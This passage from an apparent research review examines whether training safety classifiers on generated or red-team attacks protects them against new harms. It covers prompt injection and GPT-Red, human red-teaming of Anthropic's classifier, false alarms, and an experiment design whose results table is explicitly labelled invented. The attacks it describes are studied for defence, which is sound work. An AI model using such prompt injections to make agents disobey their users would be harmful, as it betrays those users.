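The test again withheld the disguise. The rules already covered the relevant kinds of dangerous request before training began. The comparison also measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the automated attacks added to the examples generated from the rules. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on low-quality attacks may make a classifier worse. In preliminary experiments, they trained chat models on successful attacks, and the protection did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

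#### An attacker that keeps learning

*GPT-Red* reports a more optimistic result about protection in new settings. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from a model that had learned by attacking other models during their training. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or an email to make a model disobey its user or developer.

The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89% on some. In a smaller controlled experiment, models trained against a learning attacker became more robust than models trained against a fixed one.

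This is evidence that protection can extend to stronger attacks and to a new area of use. However, GPT-5.6 is a general language model, not a safety classifier, and these tests all measured whether it obeyed instructions it should have ignored. A coding agent that resists a planted instruction is avoiding a familiar kind of failure in a new setting. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be recognising threats on an unfamiliar website, which is easier than recognising a harm it has never trained on.

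### False alarms on harmless text

Training on attacks can make a classifier more likely to flag harmless text, because successful attacks often look harmless. None of the first-round attacks that Dinan and colleagues sampled contained profanity, for instance, compared with 13% of the ordinary offensive messages.

After three rounds of attacks, the researchers' classifier's precision on Wikipedia comments fell from 85% to 71%, while its recall rose from 82% to 86%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, it caught about 45 more, but it wrongly flagged about 346 harmless comments, up from 141. The control trained on ordinary messages wrongly flagged about 178, so most of the increase came from the attacks rather than the extra data. The researchers had tuned the classifier for the new attacks. A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms, but probably some of the protection too.

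Training on attacks did not increase false alarms in the experiment on injuries. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier rejected 25.5% of harmless passages before that training and 24.5% afterwards. Both rates are high because the researchers chose very strict thresholds. A program that writes stories can easily discard a sentence and try another, but a forum that removed a quarter of its harmless comments would soon lose readers.

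Human red-teamers attacked Anthropic's prototype for more than 3,000 estimated hours, and none found a way to get detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, though the increase was larger for harmless questions about chemistry, the subject closest to the restricted material. The evidence for the later version's robustness comes from automated tests.

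Sharma and colleagues reduced the refusals partly by expanding the list of permitted topics, which gave the classifier more harmless examples to learn from. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators alter existing texts just enough to change the correct label, for example by changing the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. This produces harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones. The discovery task instructs its generators to write only harmful texts, so developers who wanted to train on their output would need to add harmless counterparts.

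### Learning the attacker's style

A retrained classifier may learn to recognise the attack writers instead of the harm in their attacks. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues got good results when the same annotators contributed to both the training and test data. When they withheld some annotators' texts from training, performance "dropped substantially". After that, they tested every model with some annotators' texts withheld from training.

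Part of the problem was that some annotators reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it insulted, to cover many groups and to exploit a weakness they had found. These sentences were easy for a model to learn, so the researchers banned them.

A single generator could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Discover-Adapt uses one language model with one set of instructions, so its texts may share more stylistic patterns than texts written by ten annotators. A classifier trained on thousands of these texts could do very well on the next thousand but miss the same harm in text written by a person.

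Training the generator doesn't necessarily make its attacks more varied. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker trained against one model often ended up with a narrow group of strategies. The researchers got more variety by training the attacker against many models with different weaknesses. For a toxicity classifier, developers could similarly collect attacks from several generators run against several classifiers. A fair test should still include texts written by people or by a generator that contributed nothing to the training data.

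### A test with two new categories

To find out whether discovered attacks protect against later harms, researchers need two categories that are new to the classifier. They would collect attacks in category A, retrain on them, and test on category B. Suppose A is threats and B is identity attacks:

1. Train a classifier on insults, obscenity and sexually explicit comments, after removing every comment that contains a threat or an identity attack.
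2. Give a generator seeds from the same three categories, and collect the threats it produces that the classifier misses.
3. Have people check that each text is a harmful threat, and discard any that is also an identity attack.
4. Retrain the classifier on the remaining attacks, together with harmless texts.
5. Test it on identity attacks and harmless comments, all written by people.

At a joint rate of 5%, collecting 1,000 attacks, as in one round of Dinan and colleagues' experiment, would take about 20,000 generated texts.

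The retrained classifier needs comparison with others that received the same number of ordinary examples. The results in this table are invented.

| Harmful examples added to the training data | Identity attacks caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1,000 ordinary comments from the three old categories | 104 |
| 1,000 ordinary threats | 118 |
| 1,000 generated threats that fooled the classifier | 130 |

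Training on the generated threats adds 30 detections, four of which could have come from more data about familiar harms. Ordinary threats would have added 18, so at most 12 of the 30 depend on the threats having fooled the classifier. Developers who had not yet thought of threats as a harm could not have collected ordinary ones, so for them discovery accounts for the full increase from 104 detections with more familiar data to 130 with generated threats. The gap of 12 in 200 could still be due to chance. Testing it properly would require several hundred identity attacks, which the CivilComments validation set could supply.

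All four classifiers should use thresholds that produce the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, the attack-trained classifier could catch more identity attacks just by flagging more of everything. The loss of precision in the 2019 experiment suggests this might happen.

The choice of categories also matters, because protection is more likely when A and B are similar. Five categories allow 20 ordered pairs. Training on attacks without swear words could teach a classifier to rely less on vocabulary and more on meaning, which would help it detect other politely worded harms. If so, training on disguised identity attacks should help it detect threats more than obscenity. If it helped with neither, developers would have to wait for the new harm to appear and then adapt the classifier with a few examples, as in the five-example experiment with PaLM.

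None of the retraining studies described here ran this test. Dinan and colleagues had the control group but did not separate the categories. The PaLM experiment withheld categories but used ordinary comments as training data. Padmakumar and colleagues withheld whole goals from an attacking model, not a classifier.

Researchers could use Vidgen and colleagues' dataset to run a version of this experiment with human-written attacks. The dataset identifies the annotator throughout and, from the second round on, records the type of hate in each hateful text. It includes 906 dehumanising texts and 606 threats, so a classifier could be trained on attacks of one type and tested on attacks of the other type written by different people. The researchers would first have to label or discard the 7,197 hateful texts from the first round, which have no recorded type, and remove threats from the older datasets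 used to train the original model.
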